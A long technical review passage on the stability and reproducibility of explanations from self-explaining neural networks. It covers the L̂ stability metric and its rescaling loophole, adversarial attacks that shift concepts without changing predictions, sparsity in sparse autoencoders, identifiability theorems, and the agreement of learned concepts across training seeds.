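A network might correctly read two scans of the same handwritten 7, one slightly blurrier than the other, but explain one prediction by a diagonal stroke and the other by a horizontal bar. Even if the contributions in each explanation add up exactly to the network's output, a user would have little reason to trust either explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore wanted explanations to be stable as well as faithful.

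### Measuring the worst case

They measure stability at an input x by

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x′) − θ(x)‖ / ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖,

where x′ ranges over all inputs within a small distance ε of x. This is the largest change in the relevance scores per unit change in the concepts, so lower values are better. In the running example, the concept values are (0.9, 0, 0.4) and the relevance scores for "7" are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). If a blurred copy has the values (0.88, 0, 0.41) and the scores (1.95, −1.0, 0.52), the scores have changed by 0.054 and the concepts by 0.022, a ratio of 2.41. L̂ is the highest such ratio in the neighbourhood.

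The test searches for the nearby input that changes the explanation most, relative to the change in the concepts. For the self-explaining network, the researchers could follow the network's gradients towards that input, as attackers do when they look for small changes that fool a classifier. LIME and SHAP don't provide gradients, so for these and the other rival methods the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial point from the results so far. They allowed 40 trials for LIME, which is slow, and 200 for the others. For methods that explain raw inputs, they divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input instead of the change in the concepts.

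The paper reports that the self-explaining network's explanations were consistently and substantially more stable than those of every other method, but it shows the values only in a plot. In one example, adding slight noise to an image of a digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the post-hoc explanations.

The short search probably made LIME look more stable, because 40 trials are less likely to find the worst neighbour. But LIME and SHAP estimate their explanations from random samples, and the researchers used only 100, so some of the measured instability may be sampling noise. When the network learns its concepts, its ratio divides by the change in concept values, while the ratios for the other methods divide by the change in pixels, so they can't be compared directly. The tabular datasets avoid this problem because the network uses the raw features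 as its concepts.

### What stability costs in accuracy

The gradient penalty is the part of the loss meant to keep L̂ low. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's MNIST experiments, even the strongest setting, λ = 1, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, although the student paper *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* reports a larger drop. A much weaker penalty may be enough. In the 2018 paper's examples, the explanations for slightly altered digits sometimes contradicted one another without the penalty and were steadier with λ = 0.0002.

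On the COMPAS data and a breast cancer dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy. But the penalty often raised accuracy, which somewhat surprised them, and they suggest it did so by reducing overfitting. They also compared two defendants whose records differed only in whether they were listed as African American. The model's explanations for the two were more consistent when it was trained with the penalty.

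### Why a good score can mislead

L̂ depends on the scale of the concepts. Suppose the network uses the rescaling loophole, dividing all its concept values by 10 and multiplying the relevance scores by 10. Its predictions stay the same, but for the blurred copy, the change in the scores grows from 0.054 to 0.54 and the change in the concepts shrinks from 0.022 to 0.0022. The ratio rises from 2.41 to 241, as if the explanation were 100 times less stable.

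An L1 penalty on the concept values pushes training toward smaller concept values and larger relevance scores. A stronger penalty could therefore make a network look less stable without changing its behaviour. A penalty on the relevance scores has the opposite effect and could make the network look more stable. Comparing L̂ between networks trained with different sparsity penalties is meaningless unless the scale of the concept values and relevance scores is fixed.

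L̂ also doesn't measure whether the concepts themselves are stable. Suppose another image, no further from the original than the blurred copy, has the concept values (0.2, 0, 0.9) and the same scores as the blurred copy, (1.95, −1.0, 0.52). The third concept, instead of the first, now contributes the most, so the user sees a different explanation. But the ratio is only 0.06, because the concepts have moved by 0.86 and this change is in the denominator. The explanation therefore seems far more stable for this image than for the blurred copy, which has a ratio of 2.41.

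Dividing the change in the contributions by the change in the pixels would avoid both problems. Rescaling doesn't affect contributions, and in this example they change by 0.09 for the blurred copy and by 1.44 for the other image.

### Moving the concepts but not the prediction

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that the problem with moving concepts occurs in practice. They used the original developers' code to train a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST. For each test image x with label y, they chose a target image xₜ of a different digit and searched for an altered image x* that minimised

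‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖ + λL_y(f(x*), y).

The left-hand term is small if the altered image has nearly the same concept values as the target. The other term, the classification loss, penalizes any change in the prediction. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as is usual in such tests, changes of that size can be visible as grey speckle. They are "small" in the sense that a person would still read the same digit.

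In the main example from Zheng and colleagues, the network still classified an altered 9 as a 9, but the image's concept values were close to those of a 2. They then compared distances across the whole test set to see how general this was. For a natural image, they measured how far its concept values were from those of the nearest other image of the same digit. After the attack, an image's concept values were typically closer than that to those of an image of a different digit. If anything, this comparison understates the effect, because the attack could choose from only 100 random target images, while the search for the nearest natural image covered the whole test set.

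The relevance scores hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected them to become like those of the target digit, and left open why they didn't. One possible reason is a failure that Al-Shedivat and colleagues had found in their own model, where the weights alone largely determine the class. If the relevance scores already favour "9", the concepts can change a lot before the prediction does. L̂ can't detect this kind of attack, because its ratio is very low when the concepts change a lot and the relevance scores stay steady.

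Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network whose concepts are distances to 15 learned example digits. Its relevance scores are constants, so L̂ is zero for every image, the best possible value. For one image of a 2, the nearest example before the attack was a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest example was a 0, at 0.94, and the nearest 2 was at 1.12. The network still predicted "2", even though its explanation now showed a 0 as the most similar example.

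### Concepts that switch on and off

Sparsity could make explanations more or less stable. A concept far below its threshold stays at zero when the image changes slightly, but a concept near its threshold can switch on or off. No study seems to have trained a self-explaining network with several strengths of the sparsity penalty and measured how much its explanations change when the input changes slightly. The available evidence comes from related models, mostly sparse autoencoders.

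A concept can switch on or off gradually or abruptly, depending on the rule that sets it to zero. Soft thresholding at 0.4 turns 0.39 into 0 and 0.41 into 0.01, so a concept that has just become active makes only a tiny contribution. A top-k rule can cause a much larger change. Suppose two concepts have values of 0.41 and 0.40, and only one place is left among the top k. If a slight blur reverses their order, the first falls from 0.41 to 0 and the second jumps from 0 to 0.41. If the first has a relevance score of 2.0, a contribution of 0.82 disappears from the explanation.

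Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this difference inside small language models. Li set one feature in one layer to zero and recorded how the features in the next layer changed. With top-k autoencoders, this changed the selection of active features in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change. With autoencoders that use a rectifier, at least one feature crossed zero in 69% of cases, but these features accounted for only 5% of the change. The results fit the arithmetic, though Li tested only one pair of rectifier autoencoders and altered the network's internal activity instead of its input.

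Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, changed the input itself. They paraphrased sentences and checked which features of a top-k autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 stayed active. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. They also varied k, the number of features the rule keeps, and looked at rare features, which are active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs:

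| Features kept (k) | Rare features that stayed active | Inputs with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The sparser codes were more stable. Scores further down the ranking are closer together, so with a larger k, small changes more easily reorder the features near the cutoff. The total number of features in the autoencoder made almost no difference to stability. Reconstruction was worse with a smaller k, with an error of 1.35 at k = 32 and 0.89 at k = 128 in the widest autoencoder. Some of the lost features may respond to particular words, in which case they should change when the wording does.

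Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. Widening the gap at the cutoff quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features even less stable. The second remedy was a more targeted loss term. For each feature that is active on the original sentence, it requires the feature's score on the paraphrase to stay above those of the competitors just below the cutoff. On new sentences, this raised the share of rare features that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%, and reconstruction barely worsened. The same term helped slightly with one other language model, Qwen, and not at all with another, Gemma.

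Small changes to the input affect strongly active features least. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the sets of most active features by about 30%, but none of the replacements switched off the most strongly active features the researchers tracked. An explanation that shows only the largest contributions should therefore be more stable than one that lists every active concept.

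Adding sparsity doesn't make every kind of explanation more stable. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) tested language models that classify people as having Alzheimer's disease or not. With a sparse autoencoder, two explanation methods became much more stable, but another, based directly on the units' activity, became less stable.

### When the penalty stabilises the code

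Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, come closest to testing the strength of an L1 penalty. Their encoder doesn't compute concepts in one pass through a network. For every image x, it finds the concept values z that minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where each column of D is the pattern that one concept adds to the reconstruction, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A linear classifier with fixed weights then predicts the class from z.

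A concept stays at zero as long as its pattern matches the unexplained part of the image by less than λ. The encoder gap, τ, measures how far below λ these matches are for all but a chosen number of concepts. Sulam and colleagues prove that if the image changes by ν, and ν is less than τ/2, then z changes by at most

ν / √(1 − η),

where η reflects how much the patterns overlap and lies between 0 and 1. With η = 0.19 and ν = 0.09, the concept values can move by at most 0.1.

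The gap can't be larger than λ, so the guarantee can't cover changes to the image larger than λ/2. For images scaled to a length of at most 1, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises this limit from 0.10 to 0.15. Sulam and colleagues tested both settings on MNIST, and the stronger penalty allowed guarantees against larger changes but lowered accuracy. They tested the guarantee only for predictions, but the bound on z also applies to the concepts.

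This supports the idea that an L1 penalty can make concepts more stable, but it doesn't carry over easily to the 2018 design, where a deep encoder computes the concepts in one pass and can reduce the penalty by rescaling. Sulam and colleagues fix the scale by giving every pattern a length of 1.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports a related benefit from a different kind of sparsity. Making most of the weights between the pixels and the learned components zero provably protects predictions against larger changes to the image, but the paper doesn't test explanations.

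### Overlapping concepts make the code unstable

The bound from Sulam and colleagues becomes useless as η approaches 1, which happens when patterns overlap heavily. If two patterns are identical, for example, the values (0.8, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) give the same loss. So if the patterns differ very slightly, a tiny change in the image can shift the whole 0.8 from one concept to the other.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) analyse this problem for the L1 penalty in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their bound on how much the code can change grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the active patterns' similarity matrix shrinks. For two patterns of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c, this eigenvalue is 1 − c. Raising the similarity from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.01 and makes that part of the bound ten times as large, so stability also requires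 the patterns to be diverse.

Their remedy adds λ₂ times the sum of the squared concept values to the loss, which raises the eigenvalue by 2λ₂. With λ₂ = 0.05, the eigenvalue rises from 0.01 to 0.11. The squared term also breaks the tie between the identical patterns, but unfortunately in favor of keeping both duplicates active, because the squares add up to 0.32 for (0.4, 0.4) and 0.64 for (0.8, 0). Chaudhry and colleagues note that squared penalties tend to group features in this way, which can make them harder to interpret. They combine the squared term with an L1 penalty that is weaker for frequently active features and stronger for rarely active ones.

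The proposed method provably limits how fast the ideal code can change with the input, but the experiments mainly measure unused features and reconstruction. On artificial data with strongly overlapping patterns, more than 95% of the features in a top-k autoencoder were never active, compared with about 41% for the proposed method.

### Making the encoder robust

The simplest way to stabilise relevance scores is to make them constant. Norrenbrock does this in Q-SENN, whose fixed class weights make L̂ zero and the computationally heavy gradient penalty unnecessary. But the concepts can still change, as the attack on PrototypeDL shows. Norrenbrock tested a different kind of robustness, with bird photographs whose backgrounds matched the species during training but not in the test. Q-SENN reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary network and 36.0% for the same network with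 sparse class weights alone. So sparse weights alone didn't provide the robustness, and the test didn't measure how the explanations respond to small changes.

Zheng and colleagues proposed limiting how fast the concepts can change with the input:

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

With L = 2, the image must change by at least 0.43 to move the concepts by 0.86. This limit has the same weakness as L̂, because an encoder can reduce L tenfold by dividing its outputs by 10. The limit therefore needs a fixed scale. An L1 penalty rewards smaller values, and the limit works against that penalty only if the scale is fixed for both.

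In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) uses this kind of bound to argue that a model is safer if flipping its prediction takes a larger change in the concepts. Sridhar trained a model with 312 labelled concepts on 15 bird species, adding a loss term that rewards large distances to the nearest flip, and reports that the distance rose from 0.46 to over 4,200 while accuracy fell by 2.2%. But all the concept values lie between 0 and 1, so no two lists of 312 values can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If flipping even one prediction took a change of 4,200, the linear classifier would have to predict the same species for every possible list. This is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy, so the result is poor evidence that the loss term makes the model safer.

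The better-tested remedy is adversarial training, which Zheng and colleagues also suggested. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, applied it to models with labelled concepts. During training, they repeatedly altered each image to make its predicted concepts as wrong as possible, then trained the model to predict the correct concepts anyway. To test the result, they tried to erase concepts from images without changing the prediction. The table shows how often they succeeded:

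| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and labels together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then labels | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Concepts were easiest to erase when the model had learned them together with the task. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such concepts are more likely to pick up accidental correlations with the label. Self-explaining networks also learn their concepts together with the task, so they may be similarly vulnerable.

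More recent work seeks guarantees as well as better test results. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) counts how many concepts switch state when an image changes. It also certifies how much change the model can withstand, using randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many randomly altered copies of the input.

Adversarial training requires concept labels, which a self-explaining network doesn't have. Its designers could instead train it to give an altered image the same concept values as the original. An encoder that outputs the same values for every image would meet this goal perfectly, so the reconstruction and classification losses would have to be strong enough to keep the concepts informative.

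## Whether retraining finds the same concepts

Training starts from random parameters and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and training on the same data with different seeds produces different networks. Two such networks may give an image of a 7 the same score, but one may explain the score by a diagonal stroke and the other by a blend of stroke and curve. A lender that retrained its model could then give an applicant new reasons for an unchanged decision. Each explanation could be faithful to its own network, but the concepts would depend partly on chance.

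### Mixing concepts without changing the prediction

The loss of the 2018 design leaves a lot of room for this. Let A be any invertible k-by-k matrix, meaning a table of numbers whose effect another table, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace the concepts and relevance scores with

h′(x) = A h(x) and θ′(x) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ θ(x).

Each new concept is a weighted sum of the old ones, but the class score stays the same:

θ′(x)ᵀh′(x) = θ(x)ᵀA⁻¹A h(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x).

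If the encoder and the relevance network end in linear layers, this change requires adjusting only the weights of those layers. The decoder can undo the mixture in its first layer, so the reconstruction doesn't change. The gradient penalty compares ∇ₓf with θ(x)ᵀJ(x). The new Jacobian is AJ(x), and multiplying it by the new relevance scores gives θ(x)ᵀJ(x) again, so the penalty doesn't change either. The rescaling loophole is a special case of this change.

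As an example, take two concepts and rotate them by 45 degrees:

| | Original concepts | Rotated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept values | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Relevance scores | 2.0, −1.0 | 2.12, 0.71 |
| Contributions | 2.0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Class score | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| L1 norm of the concept values | 1 | 1.41 |

The original explanation gives one reason for the class score and the rotated one gives two. Only the sparsity penalty differs between them. Weight decay discourages rescaling, but it is the same for both because a rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights. The sparsity penalty is therefore the only part of the loss that singles out individual concepts. This conclusion follows from the formulas, not from an experiment.

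The penalty may also be too weak to matter. If the 2018 paper's weight of 0.00002 multiplied the L1 norm, this rotation would raise the loss by only 0.000008.

A stronger penalty can favour the wrong concepts. Suppose the true features are a diagonal stroke and a horizontal bar, each with value 1 when present. An image with only one of them has an L1 norm of 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after. An image with both goes from (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), so its norm falls from 2 to 1.41. If more than about 41% of the images with either feature have both, the rotated concepts have the lower average norm. A rectifier would block this rotation, because the rotation gives an image with only a bar a concept value of −0.71.

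### The impossibility result

Suppose a few independent factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, generate a set of images. Researchers call a representation of the images disentangled if each of its numbers depends on only one factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that images alone aren't enough to identify the right factors. There are infinitely many ways to transform any two or more independent factors with a probability density into new factors that have exactly the same distribution, even though each new factor depends on every old one. Both sets can generate the same images with the same probabilities, so a method that uses only the images has no basis for choosing between them.

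The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, but it implies that success depends on the model's built-in assumptions fitting the data. Locatello and colleagues tested how well existing assumptions work by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors. They used six methods, including the β-VAE, with six penalty strengths and 50 seeds each. Method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and they found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without knowing the true factors.

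A self-explaining network also learns from class labels, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But labels alone don't remove the ambiguity. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove that the best-fitting linear classifier makes the same predictions from mixed concepts as from unmixed ones. They also show that this no longer holds when the classifier has to be sparse. A label that depends on one true concept may depend on several mixed ones, so a classifier limited to one concept per label would fit the labels worse using the mixed concepts.

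### When sparsity does identify the concepts

Several theorems give conditions under which sparsity identifies the right factors. The part of the model that is sparse differs between theorems, and in most of them it is not the concept values.

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, put it in the decoder, so that each observed variable depends on only a few factors. In a collection of articles, for example, each word might relate to only a few topics. Their proof requires:

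- at least two "anchor" variables for every factor, which depend on that factor alone and in the same way;
- a stronger association between two anchors of one factor than between an anchor and any other variable;
- a larger variance for each factor than its covariance with any other factor;
- unlimited data, along with some technical conditions.

The model then recovers each factor, though the factors may be in a different order and on different scales. Each change of scale is reversible but need not be linear. This holds even if the factors are correlated. In simulations, the method recovered the true factors better than an ordinary variational autoencoder. A rival method that makes the factor values sparse did worse than both. Moran and colleagues think this is because the true factors in the simulation were not sparse, and only their links to the observed variables were.

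A self-explaining network for images doesn't meet these conditions. Its decoder is not sparse, and the same pixel may show part of a stroke in one image and background in the next. Moran and colleagues say their model suits tables, where a column always means the same thing, but not images.

Lachapelle and colleagues put the sparsity in the classifier. They assume a large family of tasks that share the same concepts, with each task using only some of them. Their theorem recovers the concepts up to order and scale, even when they are correlated, under these main conditions:

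- the labels in each task depend on a weighted sum of the true concepts;
- the learned classifier for each task uses no more concepts than the true one;
- the concepts and the task weights vary enough that neither is confined to a smaller space;
- among tasks that use the same concepts, the weights don't concentrate on special values;
- for every concept, the tasks that don't use it together cover all the others.

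The last condition fails if two concepts always appear in the same tasks. With three concepts, it would hold if one task used concepts 1 and 2, another used 2 and 3, and a third used 1 and 3. In an experiment with computer-generated images of simple shapes, training with an L1 penalty on the task weights recovered the factors well at suitable penalty strengths, even when the factors were strongly correlated. Lachapelle and colleagues normalise the concepts to prevent rescaling.

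The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, whereas a digit classifier has ten classes. The 2018 design also lets the weights change from image to image. Models with fixed, sparse class weights, such as Q-SENN, come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, particularly when they classify 200 bird species. But Q-SENN restricts its weights to a few values, which is the kind of concentration the theorem rules out. The conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary, so a model that breaks them could still find the right concepts, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

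Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use differences between classes to identify concepts. They cite the 2018 model among methods that work in practice but lack theoretical support. Their key condition, "structural diversity", requires that for every concept that depends on the class, some group of classes includes exactly one with that concept, while the others in the group together have all the remaining concepts. Suppose class 1 has concepts 1 and 3, and class 3 has concepts 2 and 3. These two classes are enough to isolate concept 1. Dog breeds that all bark and have fur would fail the condition, because no breed has a trait that sets it apart.

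Their theorem also requires that:

- the concepts determine the image through a smooth, reversible function;
- the concepts are independent of one another within each class;
- the model matches the distribution of images in every class;
- training penalises the number of links between classes and concepts.

If only some concepts meet the diversity condition, the theory still guarantees that, for any two classes, the concepts that only one class has will be separated from the concepts of the other. When trained on pictures of clothing, the model found concepts for a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width.

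The digits might well be diverse enough, but a self-explaining network doesn't meet other conditions. Five concepts can't determine all 784 pixels of a digit, and the network doesn't model the distribution of images. Its sparsity penalty also applies to the concept values, not to the links between classes and concepts.

Theorems about sparse autoencoders match the sparsity penalty in the 2018 design more closely, because they assume sparse concept values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder recovers the true features completely and uniquely when almost every input contains only one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input but limits their number and requires them to point in nearly perpendicular directions. These results assume that the activity is a sum of fixed patterns, one per feature, so they don't cover a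 deep decoder that can combine concepts in more complicated ways.

### How much do separate runs agree?

Since nobody knows the true concepts in most real data, researchers measure whether separate runs find the same concepts. They usually compare the decoders of two sparse autoencoders. Each decoder stores one pattern per unit. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) pair each pattern from one run with a pattern from the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They use that average as the agreement score, where 1 means that the runs found the same patterns.

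Suppose one run finds the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second run finds (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The best pairing has similarities of 0.8 and 1, so the score is 0.9. If the second run instead finds the first run's patterns rotated by 45 degrees, both similarities and the score are 0.71, even though the two runs can reconstruct exactly the same inputs.

Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders four times on the same data, changing only the seed. For a top-k autoencoder on the vision model DINOv2, the average agreement between runs was about 0.5. They suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a new run. But an average of 0.5 could also mean that every concept has a partner with a similarity of 0.5. For this reason, other researchers count matches above a threshold, often 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a stricter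 count, which requires the encoder and the decoder to give the same pairs.

The share of features that recur across training runs varies widely. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that runs of a 131,000-unit autoencoder trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more features in common across runs than top-k autoencoders, even at the same level of sparsity.

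*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for smaller autoencoders. The researchers trained 96 top-k autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on GPT-2 and estimated the chance that a given feature would reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

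Removing the features that didn't reappear affected reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments in 38.9% of cases for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. Because unstable features had smaller effects, an explanation limited to the largest contributions might change less between runs than a full list, though the researchers didn't test explanations of class predictions in this experiment.

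Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs span nearly the same space of patterns. The runs mostly divided that space differently, as the mixing argument would lead us to expect, so a low agreement score doesn't show that they learned different information. *PhysSAE* (2026) makes a similar point about networks trained to solve physical equations, describing patterns with an average similarity of about 0.35 as different but equally valid decompositions.

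Even if two runs learn the same patterns, they may use them differently. Suppose both learn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). An encoder can represent the input (1, 1) either with the first two patterns, each with a concept value of 1, or with the third alone, with a value of 1.41. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some sets of patterns, two encoders can reconstruct the inputs equally accurately but activate different patterns on some of them. The paper therefore defines agreement to cover both the patterns and the concept values. It also proves that the values are nearly unique if patterns that occur together are sufficiently distinct and occur in varied enough combinations.

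### Does more sparsity help?

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides the best direct evidence that sparser codes are more reproducible. After training on a billion tokens (words or word fragments), about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 units were active at a time, compared with 56% when 128 were active and nearly none when 256 were. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, so researchers can often identify the doubtful ones without retraining.

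These figures agree with the theorems that require strong sparsity, and with Huang and colleagues' finding that sparser codes change less when someone paraphrases a sentence. But stronger sparsity can also distort the concepts. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter in autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma language models. Two problems became more common as the codes got sparser.

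In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a general one. A simple classifier for the letter L did significantly better with two units than with one, which suggests that the feature for L had split. For N, a second unit made hardly any difference.

The other is absorption, in which a general feature is inactive on some inputs where it should be active because a more specific feature represents it instead. Sparsity encourages this. Suppose that some digit images have only a diagonal stroke and others have a stroke and a bar, but none have only a bar. Let the stroke and the bar have perpendicular patterns of length 1. With one concept for each, an image with both has the values (1, 1) and an L1 norm of 2. If the second concept instead represents the combination, also with a pattern of length 1, the same image has the values (0, 1.41) and an L1 norm of 1.41. The reconstruction is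 equally good, and images with only a stroke are unaffected. No value is negative, so a rectifier doesn't prevent the change. The "stroke" concept is now inactive for every image that also has a bar, so its absence from an explanation no longer means that the stroke is missing.

All runs might make the same substitution because it lowers the loss, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that a concept means what its prototype images suggest.

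### Anchoring concepts to the data

Archetypal SAE restricts the decoder to make runs agree. Each pattern must be a weighted average of real data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the points (4, 0) and (0, 4) give the pattern (1, 3). In an ordinary autoencoder, a pattern can point in any direction, including ones unlike anything in the data.

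Averaging over hundreds of millions of data points would be too expensive, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each pattern move a limited distance away from the average. These are the results for DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts:

| Method | Agreement between runs | Variance explained by the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with an L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
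| Top-k autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Convex matrix factorisation, an older method | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The relaxed version's concepts agree across training runs almost as well as the older method's, and it reconstructs almost as well as a top-k autoencoder. But part of the gain in agreement may come from a shared starting point. The published pseudocode starts each pattern at a particular cluster centre instead of a random position, so runs that reuse the same centres begin with the same patterns.

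A test with known answers suggests that the concepts also improved. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether they could detect each object from a single concept. With DINOv2, the relaxed version averaged 94.5% accuracy and the top-k autoencoder 81.4%. Convex matrix factorisation averaged only 76.5% despite having the highest agreement in the table, so reproducible concepts aren't necessarily the right ones.

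The relaxed version still learns overlapping patterns. Its coherence, a measure of how alike the most similar patterns are, was 0.973, compared with 0.728 for the top-k autoencoder. Near-duplicates like these make it harder to tell which of two concepts is active, even if every run finds both.

### Concepts that need more than one number

Some concepts may be unstable because a single number can't represent them. The orientation of a curve, for instance, wraps around, so 359 degrees is next to 0. An ordinary sparse autoencoder needs many units to cover the circle, each responding to a narrow range of angles, and different training runs could divide it in different places.

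Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore group the numbers into blocks and make the blocks sparse. The penalty applies to the length of each block, ‖z‖. One of their three versions replaces soft thresholding with

z → max(1 − t/‖z‖, 0) × z.

With t = 0.4, the block (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (0.36, 0.48), and a block shorter than 0.4 becomes zero. The block switches on or off as a unit, and its length shows the concept's strength. The individual values show which variety of the concept is present, such as the angle of the curve.

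Rotating the values within a block doesn't change its length, so the rotation from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) has no effect on this penalty, even though it raises the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. Fel and colleagues intend this, because they regard the block as the concept and the choice of axes inside it as arbitrary. They interpret a block by finding the directions in which its contributions vary most.

In a simulation with known curved concepts, the three block-sparse versions recovered between 93% and 97% of each concept's variance, while a top-k autoencoder recovered about 53%. On the vision model DINOv3, the average block used about three dimensions, even when the researchers allowed 16. Another block in DINOv3 tracked how brightly the sun lit an object, whatever the object was. In an older image network, InceptionV1, a single block covered all the curve orientations that earlier studies had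 assigned to many separate detectors. The main experiments tested recovery, compression and control of image generation, but did not test whether different runs agreed. Fel and colleagues expect that blocks would need changes to suit language or video.

Blocks could make the explanations of a self-explaining network more reproducible too. In the rotation example, the contributions changed from 2.0 and 0 to 1.5 and 0.5. If the two concepts form one block, its total contribution is 2.0 in both cases. The total stays the same under any invertible mixing of the concepts inside a block, as long as the relevance scores compensate. The user would get fewer, broader reasons and would need a picture of the whole block to interpret each one.

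### Concepts trained together with a classifier

The measurements on sparse autoencoders probably understate how much a self-explaining network can change when it is retrained. Two autoencoders trained on the same frozen network can disagree only in how they divide up its activity. Retraining a self-explaining network can change its encoder, relevance scores and predictions, so two runs may produce networks that work differently, each correctly described by its own concepts.

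The model of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues is an intermediate case. Its classifier predicts from the autoencoder's concepts, but the autoencoder learns those concepts by reconstructing a network's activity, as in the other experiments, and not from class labels.

Training on labels could make the concepts more reproducible, since it rewards the same useful features in every run. It could also favour class detectors, which separate runs would easily find again. The mixing argument applies either way, because the classification loss depends only on the sum of the contributions. Having few concepts doesn't remove the ambiguity, since a rotation needs only two.

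No study seems to have trained a self-explaining network with several seeds and measured whether its learned concepts agree. A deep decoder has no list of patterns to compare, but researchers could pair concepts from two runs by how strongly their values correlate on the same test images. They could also try to predict each concept in one run from a weighted sum of all the concepts in the other. If these predictions were accurate but the paired concepts correlated poorly, the runs would have learned the same information and mixed it differently. Repeating the test at several penalty strengths, with the scale of the concepts fixed, would show whether sparsity makes individual concepts more reproducible.
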